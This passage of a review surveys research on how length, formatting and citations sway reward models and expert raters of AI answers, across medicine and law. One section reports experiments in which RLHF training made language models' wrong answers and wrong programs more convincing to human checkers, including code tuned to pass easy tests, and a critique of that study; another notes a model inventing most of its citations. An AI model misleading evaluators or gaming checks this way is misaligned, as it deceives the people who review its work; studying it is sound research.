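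Retraining is expensive, so other researchers adjust the scores of a reward model that is already trained. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) illustrates the bias towards length and formatting with two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other is longer, uses bold type and attributes the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". Without correction, the reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer slightly higher.

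Their method finds neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with an answer's length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question, exclamation marks or bold type. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method sets those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their typical values. This reversed the ranking of the two answers about leaves.

The benchmark results are less impressive than the example. The table shows how often FsfairX picked the better of two answers when that answer was longer and when it was shorter. The alternatives are a fixed penalty per character and a regression that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it.

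| Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Fixed penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Regression on length | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Resetting neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids a trade-off, and it did not make FsfairX worse at recognising good long answers. But it hardly made it better at recognising good short ones, while the crude penalty gained seven points on the short answers and lost less than two on the long ones. On a different benchmark, the regression overcorrected badly, and FsfairX's accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when the better answer was also the more polished one.

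The researchers also used the corrected scores to train Llama 3. Judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the resulting model won somewhat more comparisons than a model trained with the uncorrected scores, but its answers were only about 1% shorter. The fixed penalty made answers about 21% shorter. Resetting neurons may improve training in some way, but a firm that wants shorter drafts for its lawyers would do better with the penalty.

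These corrections remove some of the wrong reasons for a high score, but none of them trains a reward model to identify correct answers. A model that cannot distinguish real court decisions from invented ones still cannot do so after its preference for bold type is removed.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues ran one experiment with a reward model that imitated human evaluations and another with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second, people's acceptance of wrong answers to questions about long passages rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The 35 people who checked these answers were native English speakers recruited online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They earned twice as much for a correct decision as for an incorrect one.

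A third experiment used programming problems. The checkers were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. They accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained and 47.9% afterwards, even though they spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

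Training made the wrong programs harder to read, so better presentation cannot explain the result for programs. The wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The students could no longer follow the code, so they relied on a handful of simple tests. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, and the wrong programs often passed the students' tests too. Fluency research would predict the opposite, that code would be less convincing when it was harder to read. A draft that is hard to follow can get past a reviewer if the difficulty leads her to rely on a check that the draft happens to pass.

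Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiments' code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported serious flaws. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the language model during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories, so they could only score arguments on how plausible they sounded. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

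Chandna and colleagues then repeated the arena-vote version of the training. They supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended on more than one feature of the set-up.

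Chandna and colleagues replicated the study only in part. They did not repeat the experiment with human checkers or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only that these experiments show how often ordinary training does so. No full replication with people seems to have appeared.

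The evidence about readers still holds: people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever had made those models persuasive. Human graders can also have the same flaw as the reward models. A professional who grades a summary without opening the source document can reward only how plausible it sounds, and training a model on many such grades would create the same incentive as in the experiment.

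## Doctors rating chatbot answers of different lengths

In many medical studies, specialists rate chatbot answers. The researchers usually want to compare chatbots with each other or with doctors, but they often count the words too. Across these studies, the link between length and ratings ranges from very strong to nonexistent.

### A strong link in a hip-surgery benchmark

The strongest link between answer length and doctors' ratings comes from Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*. Between November 2024 and February 2025, they put 26 questions about when to replace an arthritic hip to GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Advanced and Consensus Premium, a system that answers from research papers. Three orthopaedic surgeons rated the 130 answers from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) for accuracy, and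 from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness. The surgeons did not know which system had written each answer, but they could check it against the numbered recommendation in a German clinical guideline on which the question was based. They settled disagreements by discussion and recorded only the agreed score.

Among answers to the same question, each doubling of the word count went with 16.2 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 16.2 multiplies the chance by less than that. For example, a 20% chance of an "excellent" rating is odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 16.2 gives about 4, or an 80% chance.

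The 95% interval runs from 6.8 to 38.7, which in the same example means a chance of 63% to 91%. It is wide because there were only 26 questions and the ratings carried little information, since the surgeons gave 106 of the 130 answers one of the top two scores.

Differences between the systems explain part of the link. GPT-4o's answers were the longest, at 78 words on average, and had the highest average accuracy rating, 3.69. Consensus Premium's were the shortest, at 32 words, and had the lowest, 2.54. If GPT-4o's answers were more accurate, length and ratings would rise together even if the surgeons ignored length. Adjusting for the system lowers the odds ratio to 10.3, with an interval from 3.6 to 29.7, so longer answers still tended to get higher ratings than shorter ones from the same system.

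Completeness is probably the main reason for what remains, because the answers were so short. The guideline's recommendations averaged 28 words, which leaves room for one or two facts. If a recommendation has three parts, going from 30 words to 60 may let a system cover all of them, and a surgeon comparing the answer with the guideline should then rate it higher. Completeness also counted somewhat toward the accuracy score, since the top score was for answers that needed no clarification. Alalman and colleagues observe that Consensus Premium's short answers tended to leave things out.

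Length was even more strongly linked to comprehensiveness ratings, with an odds ratio of 33.5. Longer answers may have covered more of the guideline, but a halo effect could produce the same result, and the researchers say they cannot rule one out. Longer answers did not always get higher ratings. GPT-4 used 20% fewer words than GPT-4o but had almost the same average accuracy rating, 3.62.

### No link in a study of back surgery

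Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, found no relationship between an answer's length and its accuracy ratings. In March and April 2026, they tested the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) and Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.6) on 30 questions that patients often ask after lumbar fusion, an operation that joins bones in the lower spine. Three neurosurgeons, who did not know which model had written each answer, independently rated the answers on four-point scales. Because no single guideline covers recovery from the operation, the neurosurgeons had no answer key and relied on published evidence and accepted practice.

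Across the 90 answers, word count had almost no relationship with accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means that longer answers always rated higher. Longer answers tended to score slightly lower on quality, the total of the scores for clarity, completeness, relevance and patient safety (rank correlation −0.24).

The length of the answers probably explains some of the contrast with the hip study. ChatGPT's answers averaged 294 words, Gemini's 445 and Claude's 462. Even the shortest answer had 227 words, nearly three times GPT-4o's average in the hip study. At that length, an answer about when a patient can shower has probably covered the essentials. In the French preference votes, too, the link between length and winning was much weaker among longer answers. The relative differences in length were also smaller than in the hip study. Claude's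 average answer was 1.6 times as long as ChatGPT's, while in the hip study GPT-4o's was 2.4 times as long as Consensus Premium's.

But the ratings may also have hidden a link between length and accuracy scores. The neurosurgeons gave the top accuracy score in 77% of cases, and no answer averaged below 3, which left little variation for length to explain. They also disagreed a lot about the rest. The reliability of their averaged accuracy scores was only 0.50, so roughly half of the variation in those scores was noise. That much noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.21, which could easily go undetected in a study of 90 answers.

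The two analyses also differed in that Alalman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, while Kara and Işık pooled all 30 questions. If difficult questions led to longer answers and lower ratings, pooling could hide a benefit of length. The negative link between length and quality may also partly reflect the rating scale, because the neurosurgeons were supposed to lower the relevance score for unnecessary material. Some of the link also comes from Gemini's long answers, which scored worse than ChatGPT's short ones. Claude was the only model whose own answers had a clear negative correlation between length and quality (−0.43).

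So the contrast is weak evidence that orthopaedic surgeons are more easily impressed by length than neurosurgeons. More likely, extra words add more to an answer of 30 words than to one of 300.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that found a small positive link between length and rating. Six Rwandan general practitioners rated about 3,000 answers that five AI models and other Rwandan clinicians had written to questions from community health workers. The raters had no answer key, and the description of the rating procedure does not mention blinding. Each increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 1.20 times the odds of a higher rating, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. This figure cannot be compared directly with the hip study's 16.2, which is for a doubling of length.

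Williams and colleagues call this a bias towards longer answers, but suggest that a preference for comprehensive answers might explain it. The bias varied widely among AI judges, with odds ratios of 1.11 for MedGemma, 1.20 for GPT-5 and 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the researchers had told all of them not to let length influence their ratings.

### Short answers from doctors and long ones from chatbots

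Chatbots often write several times as much as doctors, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of who wrote the answer. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, tried to separate the two statistically. Six senior British diabetes specialists answered patients' questions about readings from glucose monitors. Working without an answer key, they then rated each other's answers and those of a system built on GPT-5.1. The system's answers averaged 211 words and scored 4.37 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 73 words and 3.58 for the specialists' answers. The system also scored higher on clinical accuracy, at 4.40 compared with 3.84.

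The lengths could have been much closer if all the specialists had followed Guo and colleagues' optional suggestion to write 150 to 250 words. One specialist averaged 191 words, but the other five averaged only about 49.

When the researchers included both source and word count in their analysis, length had no significant link with overall quality. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the system did not win merely by writing more. One person probably wrote most of the specialists' longer answers, so there is little basis for estimating how a typical specialist's answer would have been rated at 200 words. The raters also barely agreed about accuracy, with a reliability of only 0.22 even after averaging three ratings per answer.

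*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared replies to 59 messages that patients had sent to their clinicians, and found an even wider gap in length. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, or two or three sentences, while replies from a GPT system at Stanford averaged 1,471. Thirty lay volunteers, not doctors, rated their satisfaction with the replies without an answer key, and gave the AI replies 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.05. The paper reports hiding the source from six clinicians who separately rated quality and empathy, but doesn't mention hiding it from the volunteers.

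Length predicted satisfaction with the clinicians' replies, with a standardised coefficient of 0.23, meaning that a reply one standard deviation longer scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. For the AI replies, the coefficient was 0.10 and not significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity may lower satisfaction, which is plausible and would fit the hip study. But judging by the reported p-values, chance could easily produce a gap this large between the two coefficients (p ≈ 0.2).

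In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study about weight-loss surgery, patients rated length directly on a scale where 1 was far too short, 3 was ideal and 5 was far too long. Physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's averaged 3.4. The patients also rated the model's answers much higher for completeness, at 4.5 compared with 3.4 for the physicians'. Readers can evidently find an answer slightly too long and still prefer it to a less complete one.

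Longer answers did not help the chatbot in Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), *Human vs. artificial intelligence*. The researchers used 70 real questions that a German hospital's drug information centre received in 2023, nearly all from physicians. The median answer was 186 words for ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, and 77 for the centre's physicians. Three evaluators, with one, four and 23 years of professional experience, compared the answers without an answer key.

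| Evaluator's experience | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found an error in the physicians' answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| 23 years | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The three evaluators were not supposed to know which answers came from ChatGPT, but they identified them almost every time. They were also authors of the study, so a bias against AI may have contributed to their verdicts. Still, some of the errors were serious by any standard, such as ChatGPT describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The most experienced evaluator found the most errors in both sets of answers, which suggests that knowledge helped in spotting them. However, the evaluators often disagreed about which answers contained errors.

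Krichevsky and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' in 78.6% of cases. The median answer in the 2023 study was 211 words for ChatGPT and 52 for the physicians. The gap in length was similar in both studies, yet the preferences were nearly opposite. Ayers and colleagues took their questions from members of the public on a social media forum, while the German questions were mostly about complicated drug treatment for particular patients. The German physicians also typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on an answer, and a senior colleague approved it.

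Greater length is therefore not enough to make doctors prefer an answer they can see is wrong. The doctors did not see a 77-word version with the same errors, though, so length may still have made them judge ChatGPT's answers less harshly.

### Why these ratings cannot isolate length

All of these studies measured the accuracy of each answer only by the doctors' ratings, so a high score might mean that an answer was correct or only that it looked correct to the doctor. This is true even of the hip study, where the surgeons used the guideline when rating the answers but nobody separately recorded which statements were wrong.

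Adjusting for completeness would not solve the problem if the same raters also scored completeness. A surgeon who assumes that a long answer is thorough may give it higher scores for both comprehensiveness and accuracy. It would be better for someone else to count how many of the guideline's points each answer covers and how many false statements it contains. An analyst could then check whether longer answers still received higher ratings when these counts were equal.

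Length can also reveal who wrote an answer, which blinding is meant to prevent. The diabetes specialists identified the source correctly in 81% of their ratings. If doctors have learned that chatbots write more, their existing opinions of AI may raise or lower their ratings of long answers. Most of the diabetes specialists gave higher scores to answers they believed were AI-written. By contrast, the Rwandan doctors had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating to answers from fellow clinicians. A link between length and ratings may therefore partly reflect beliefs about authorship.

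Ratings like these are still useful for finding out what doctors approve of in practice. But none of these studies repeated Goldberg and colleagues' padding trial with medical answers, so the ratings can't show whether a doctor would trust the same advice more if it were padded. Such a trial would not be hard to start. Alalman and colleagues offer the original answers on request, and another team could pad them without adding medical content and have new surgeons rate them.

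### Length penalties in medical benchmarks

Some benchmarks score answers against specific criteria rather than by overall impression. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for each health conversation, such as whether the answer gives the right dose of a drug, and an AI model checks which ones an answer meets. Repeating a sentence should earn nothing, but a longer answer has more chances to include something the criteria cover.

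In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured this effect on their own, similar benchmark. They told DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to give concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median length of DeepSeek's answers rose from about 500 characters to 1,900, and that of Qwen's from about 800 to 2,500. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. This is a large effect for a benchmark on which the second- and third-placed models were only 0.003 apart.

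This is closer to an experiment than the doctors' ratings are, because the researchers changed the length themselves. But it does not isolate the effect of padding, since a model asked for detail will usually add relevant facts. An automated grader scored the answers. It agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of the judgements they checked, but each judgement covered a single criterion, which leaves less room for a general impression than rating the whole answer does.

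Other developers adjust their scores for length. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes further medical training for several open models, subtracts 1.47 points from HealthBench scores for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The table shows how much such adjustments can matter, though only scores within the same comparison should be set against each other.

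| Comparison | Version | Score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training, all of HealthBench | Apertus-70B before training | 39.4 | 35.7 |
| | Apertus-70B after training | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Two models, HealthBench Hard | KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 |
| | GPT-5.6-sol | 38.59 | 41.21 |
| Two training rewards, HealthBench Hard | Each criterion scored separately | 56.19 | 3.82 |
| | One score for the whole list | 50.50 | 31.94 |

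Medical training raised Apertus-70B's score by 10.0 points, but its answers also grew from 3,250 characters to 5,061. Less than half of the improvement remained after the adjustment for length.

The other results in the table come from *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han and colleagues, 2026). The medical model KMed-31B beat GPT-5.6-sol by about 3 points on the difficult part of HealthBench before the adjustment and lost by 16 points after it. On these questions, KMed-31B scored 24 points higher for completeness than the general model it was built from, but only 9 points higher for accuracy and 3 points lower for communication quality. Much of its higher score therefore came from including more of what the physicians had listed rather than from making fewer mistakes.

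Finally, Heo and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding a model during training. When the judge scored each criterion separately and the scores were added up, the model's answers became about twice as long as when the judge gave one score for the whole list. They suggest that separate scoring rewards the model for writing until it has met every criterion, while a judge giving one overall score may stop raising it once the answer seems good enough. They chose overall scoring for their final model, although it is less precise and judges who form a general impression may be vulnerable to a halo effect.

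Length penalties can also be too strong. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench that uses clinicians' own requests and penalises long answers. Before any penalty, the system's answers of under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, because they left out required items. Those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Different questions may call for different lengths, so these averages do not prove that length caused the scores. But they fit the contrast between the hip and back studies, with most of the benefit coming from the first few hundred words. The developers told the system to "cut verbosity, never content", and its average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789.

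The fixed length penalty in *MeditronFO* lowers an answer's score by 1.47 points for an extra 500 characters, whether they repeat the diagnosis or warn about a dangerous drug interaction. A large drop in a model's score after this adjustment shows that the score depended on long answers, but a doctor choosing between models would still have to read some of those answers to find out whether the extra text was useful.

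## How citations change what doctors and other readers accept

Unlike padding, a citation gives a doctor a source she can check, so the same reference can be evidence for one reader and decoration for another. Whether a citation is present, whether the reader believes it supports the answer, and whether it does are separate questions. In the lease example, the long version cited two real court decisions that had no bearing on the date of 12 October, though a hurried lawyer might have believed they supported it.

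### Citations that readers rarely open

Votes on AI systems that search the web suggest that people like citations whether or not they support the claims they are attached to. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,650 votes from March to May 2025. Answers with more citations tended to win. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209 in a Bradley–Terry model like the one LMSYS used for style control, compared with 0.334 for length. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same weight (0.285 and 0.273), while citations that contradicted the claim had no detectable link with winning.

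Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users, but stress that their analysis is correlational. It also has a confound, because they counted claims with citations attached. An answer with more irrelevant citations therefore also made more claims, and voters may have liked the claims.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) used random assignment to test how citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions and got answers of up to three sentences, with no citations, one or five. The citations were numbers in brackets, and readers saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over the number. Some participants got addresses of relevant pages, and others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

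On a ten-point scale, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. In the researchers' regression, valid citations added 0.39 points, while random ones added only 0.13. The researchers state in the abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but by a rough calculation 0.13 points is only about one standard error, so this comparison is weak evidence for that claim.

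The lower trust in answers with random citations is odd, because a random citation looked exactly like a valid one until a reader checked it, and so should have raised trust just as much. Readers moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27 points, but answers with random citations that readers had checked still averaged 7.55. Checking a random citation also didn't lower a reader's trust in later answers. The lower trust was therefore probably in large part a chance difference between two groups of people.

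A much larger experiment had similar results. In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Adding clickable references raised trust by a small amount, 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. For people who saw references, they also replaced one link in each of three answers, usually with a broken link and sometimes with one to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which could be chance. Participants with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad links, even in the first answer, which participants studied longest.

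The replacement was mild because the other links in the same answer still worked, so the experiment can't show how people react when every reference is bad. Both experiments measured trust in answers without testing whether people accepted known errors, and their participants were members of the public.

Doctors may not examine citations much more closely than other readers do. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026, *PLOS Digital Health*), five hospital physicians in Israel rated 150 AI answers to questions about their own difficult cases. The answers came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the medical system OpenEvidence. A researcher then checked whether each cited work existed, whether its details were right and whether it was relevant to the case.

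The physicians' satisfaction had only weak and inconsistent correlations with the quality of the citations. About 65% of o1's citations referred to works that did not exist, but the physicians were no less satisfied with its answers. OpenEvidence invented no references, and the physicians were no more satisfied with its answers. The questionnaire covered qualities such as clarity, relevance and length but not references, so these results don't show that the citations fooled the physicians. Ben Shitrit and colleagues also had only five raters and did not assess whether the medical advice was right. But the physicians did rate whether the report was reliable for complex medical questions, and a physician who had found that most of its references were invented would surely have marked it down. The most likely explanation is that the physicians seldom looked up the references.

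### What physicians did when they judged the citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system called CORA that answers questions about skin disease. It searches clinical guidelines and a standard textbook, checks whether the results are sufficient, and searches again up to twice if they are not. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used. The study with physicians used Llama-4 Scout, which is weaker than the leading models of 2026.

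The 46 physicians, all working in dermatology, came from 21 countries and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. The researchers told them to judge support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. They could then keep or change their own answer.

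The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain could have come from thinking again.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. They grouped these decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one citation supportive.

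| Situation | Desirable response | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Adopts CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Keeps own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's advice, they were more likely to take it whether it was right or wrong, which looks like leniency. They gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one, and in 2 of 25 cases when they did not. The gap is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few cases. The 95% interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%.

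A bigger problem is that the study did not randomise perceived support. The physicians decided for themselves whether a citation was supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already half-persuaded by a wrong answer would be more likely both to see support for it and to switch to it. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and might have persuaded physicians even without citations. The study therefore shows that perceived support predicts deference, but not that citations caused it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations.

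Perceived support was also a useful signal, so some deference was reasonable. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when they did not. The physicians got 101 of the 144 decisions in the table's "supportive" column right, and would have got 121 right if they had always taken CORA's answer. If the only goal is a higher average score, it would be reasonable to tell these physicians to defer more. But a hospital that relies on physicians to catch CORA's mistakes should worry about the 15 correct answers they gave up.

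Several features of the study made the citations easier to judge than they would be in a clinic. The passages were on the screen, and Llama-4 Scout, which was not given CORA's chosen answer, had highlighted the sentences relevant to the question. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that reputation would not affect the ratings. They also drew the questions from the 45.5% for which CORA had rated its evidence sufficient. On other questions the passages would probably have been less relevant, which might have discouraged physicians or led them to misjudge support more often.

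### When sources helped people reject wrong answers

The best evidence that sources can protect readers comes from an experiment that randomly varied whether answers included them. In August 2024, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Answers came with or without an explanation from GPT-4o, and with or without three links found using the search engine Perplexity.

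The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer alone | Explanation only | Sources only | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Sources thus helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas explanations made people agree more with both. Longer explanations had similarly raised readers' confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. When Theta gave both sources and an explanation, as many AI products do, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when it gave the answer alone.

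Sources also made wrong answers look better. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43, although only 31.8% of those final answers were right. Sources can therefore make an answer seem more authoritative, even though some readers use them to find the error.

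Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click and 19.5% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and usually accurate. Participants could therefore use the links to catch wrong answers, and 45 wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. Kim and colleagues warn that worthless or broken links might instead increase reliance by making an answer look more trustworthy.

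Citations can also point to calculations. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each with 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Participants rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Some saw only the statements, some also saw a panel with the steps and results behind each figure, and others also saw the Python code and its output.

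All ten statements in the first experiment were correct. Participants rated them 2.55 on average with citations to the steps, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. Because none of the statements were wrong, the higher ratings with citations or code could reflect either better understanding or more leniency.

For the second experiment, Law and colleagues put errors into four of the ten statements. One gave a figure for shoppers aged 45 to 70 that actually covered all ages. Participants who saw no explanation rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the right ones, at 1.63 and 1.11. Those who saw citations rated the wrong statements −2.17 and the right ones 2.79.

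The citations alone did not produce this apparently dramatic improvement in discrimination. The system had also checked the statements and marked each error in red, both in the statement and in the panel. A reader who rejects a figure marked in red may only be trusting the marking. To separate the effect of the panels from that of the marks, the researchers would need one group that saw the panels without red marks and another that saw red marks without the panels.

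The group with code better shows what checkable evidence does by itself, because nothing marked the errors for them. They rated the wrong statements 0.03 and the right ones 2.40. Evidence without a warning helped considerably, but it left them undecided about the wrong statements on average. Sixteen of the 30 were beginners at coding or had no experience, so a clearer display of the same evidence might have helped them more.

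### Whether ease of checking explains the difference

Citations may help when they are quick to check and mislead otherwise, which could reconcile these results and fits part of the evidence. Anyone who opened a page about Brazil's population could settle the question in seconds. Ding and colleagues found that readers who checked random citations trusted those answers no more than uncited ones, although people who check may be more sceptical to begin with.

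But making citations quick to check is not enough if readers have no reason to check them. Li and Aral's participants could have discovered a broken link with one click, yet broken links made no detectable difference to their trust. The elaboration likelihood model would predict this for people with little at stake.

This explanation fits the CORA study less well. Opening the source took no time, the relevant sentences were highlighted and the physicians had to rate every passage, yet they still gave up most of their correct answers when they saw support for a wrong one. They probably had trouble deciding what a passage proved. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct. The physicians often disagreed about whether a passage supported CORA's answer, which suggests that even specialists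 found this hard to judge.

A population figure directly contradicts a wrong answer about Brazil, but a guideline passage about a rash may omit the detail that separates two treatments, so a physician has to infer the missing step. If she has just read CORA's conclusion, she may infer a step that leads to it. A better explanation is therefore that citations protect readers who check them when the source plainly settles the question, and are most likely to mislead when the source is on the right topic but leaves the decisive point to inference.

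The same distinction matters in other professions. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a court decision exists, and doing so would have caught the invented cases that some lawyers have cited in court filings. Checking whether a real decision supports the argument takes much longer. If a tool confirms only that references exist, real references that don't support the claim will still get through, and readers might trust them more than before.

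This explanation comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues tested laypeople on trivia with a system that was right half the time, while CORA's users were specialists working with a system that was usually right. Physicians who have seen a system give mostly good answers have more reason to accept an answer they are unsure about.

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would test the explanation properly. Researchers would show physicians right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, only match its topic, or contradict it, or with no passages at all. If physicians accepted more wrong answers with passages that only match the topic than with no passages, the citations themselves would be misleading them. Varying the time allowed would also show how much of the protection disappears when physicians have one minute per question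 instead of ten.

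## Lawyers and law professors judging AI answers

Many legal questions have no source that settles them, so a lawyer has to judge an answer by whether its reasoning is sound. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professors from 14 American law schools to make such judgements. The professors all teach contract law from the same casebook, and they preferred AI answers to their peers' about three times out of four.

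Each professor submitted eight questions of the sort students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, divided equally among cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical situations and policy. One was whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues, with instructions to spend at most three minutes on each and to avoid research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model when the professors judged the answers in August 2025, answered all 40. So did NotebookLM, a Google tool that runs largely on the same model and could consult the casebook.

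The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers, without knowing who had written them. Each pair contained one model's answer and either a professor's answer or the other model's. The professors had to choose the answer they would rather give a student, considering clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching. They could also flag any answer so poor that it would harm learning.

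The two models won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors on average. The most successful professor won 51.15% of comparisons with the models and the least successful 2.96%. Every professor chose the models' answers more often than colleagues'. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful and 12.06% of the professors', though the rates for individual professors ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%.

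The three-minute limit makes the professors a weak benchmark. The German physicians whose answers easily beat ChatGPT 3.5's had far more time. But the limit matters less for understanding what impresses expert readers, because the judges were choosing between the answers they saw, regardless of how those were produced.

### How closely the answers matched in length

Salinas and colleagues tried to keep the models from winning through longer answers. They based their length limits on the sample answers that the professors had submitted with their questions. They told both models to write 50 to 108 words, the range of the middle half of the samples, and ideally around 90, which was about the average. The models could use up to 155 words, the length of the longest sample, only if nuance required it. The prompts also prohibited bullet points, filler and restating the question.

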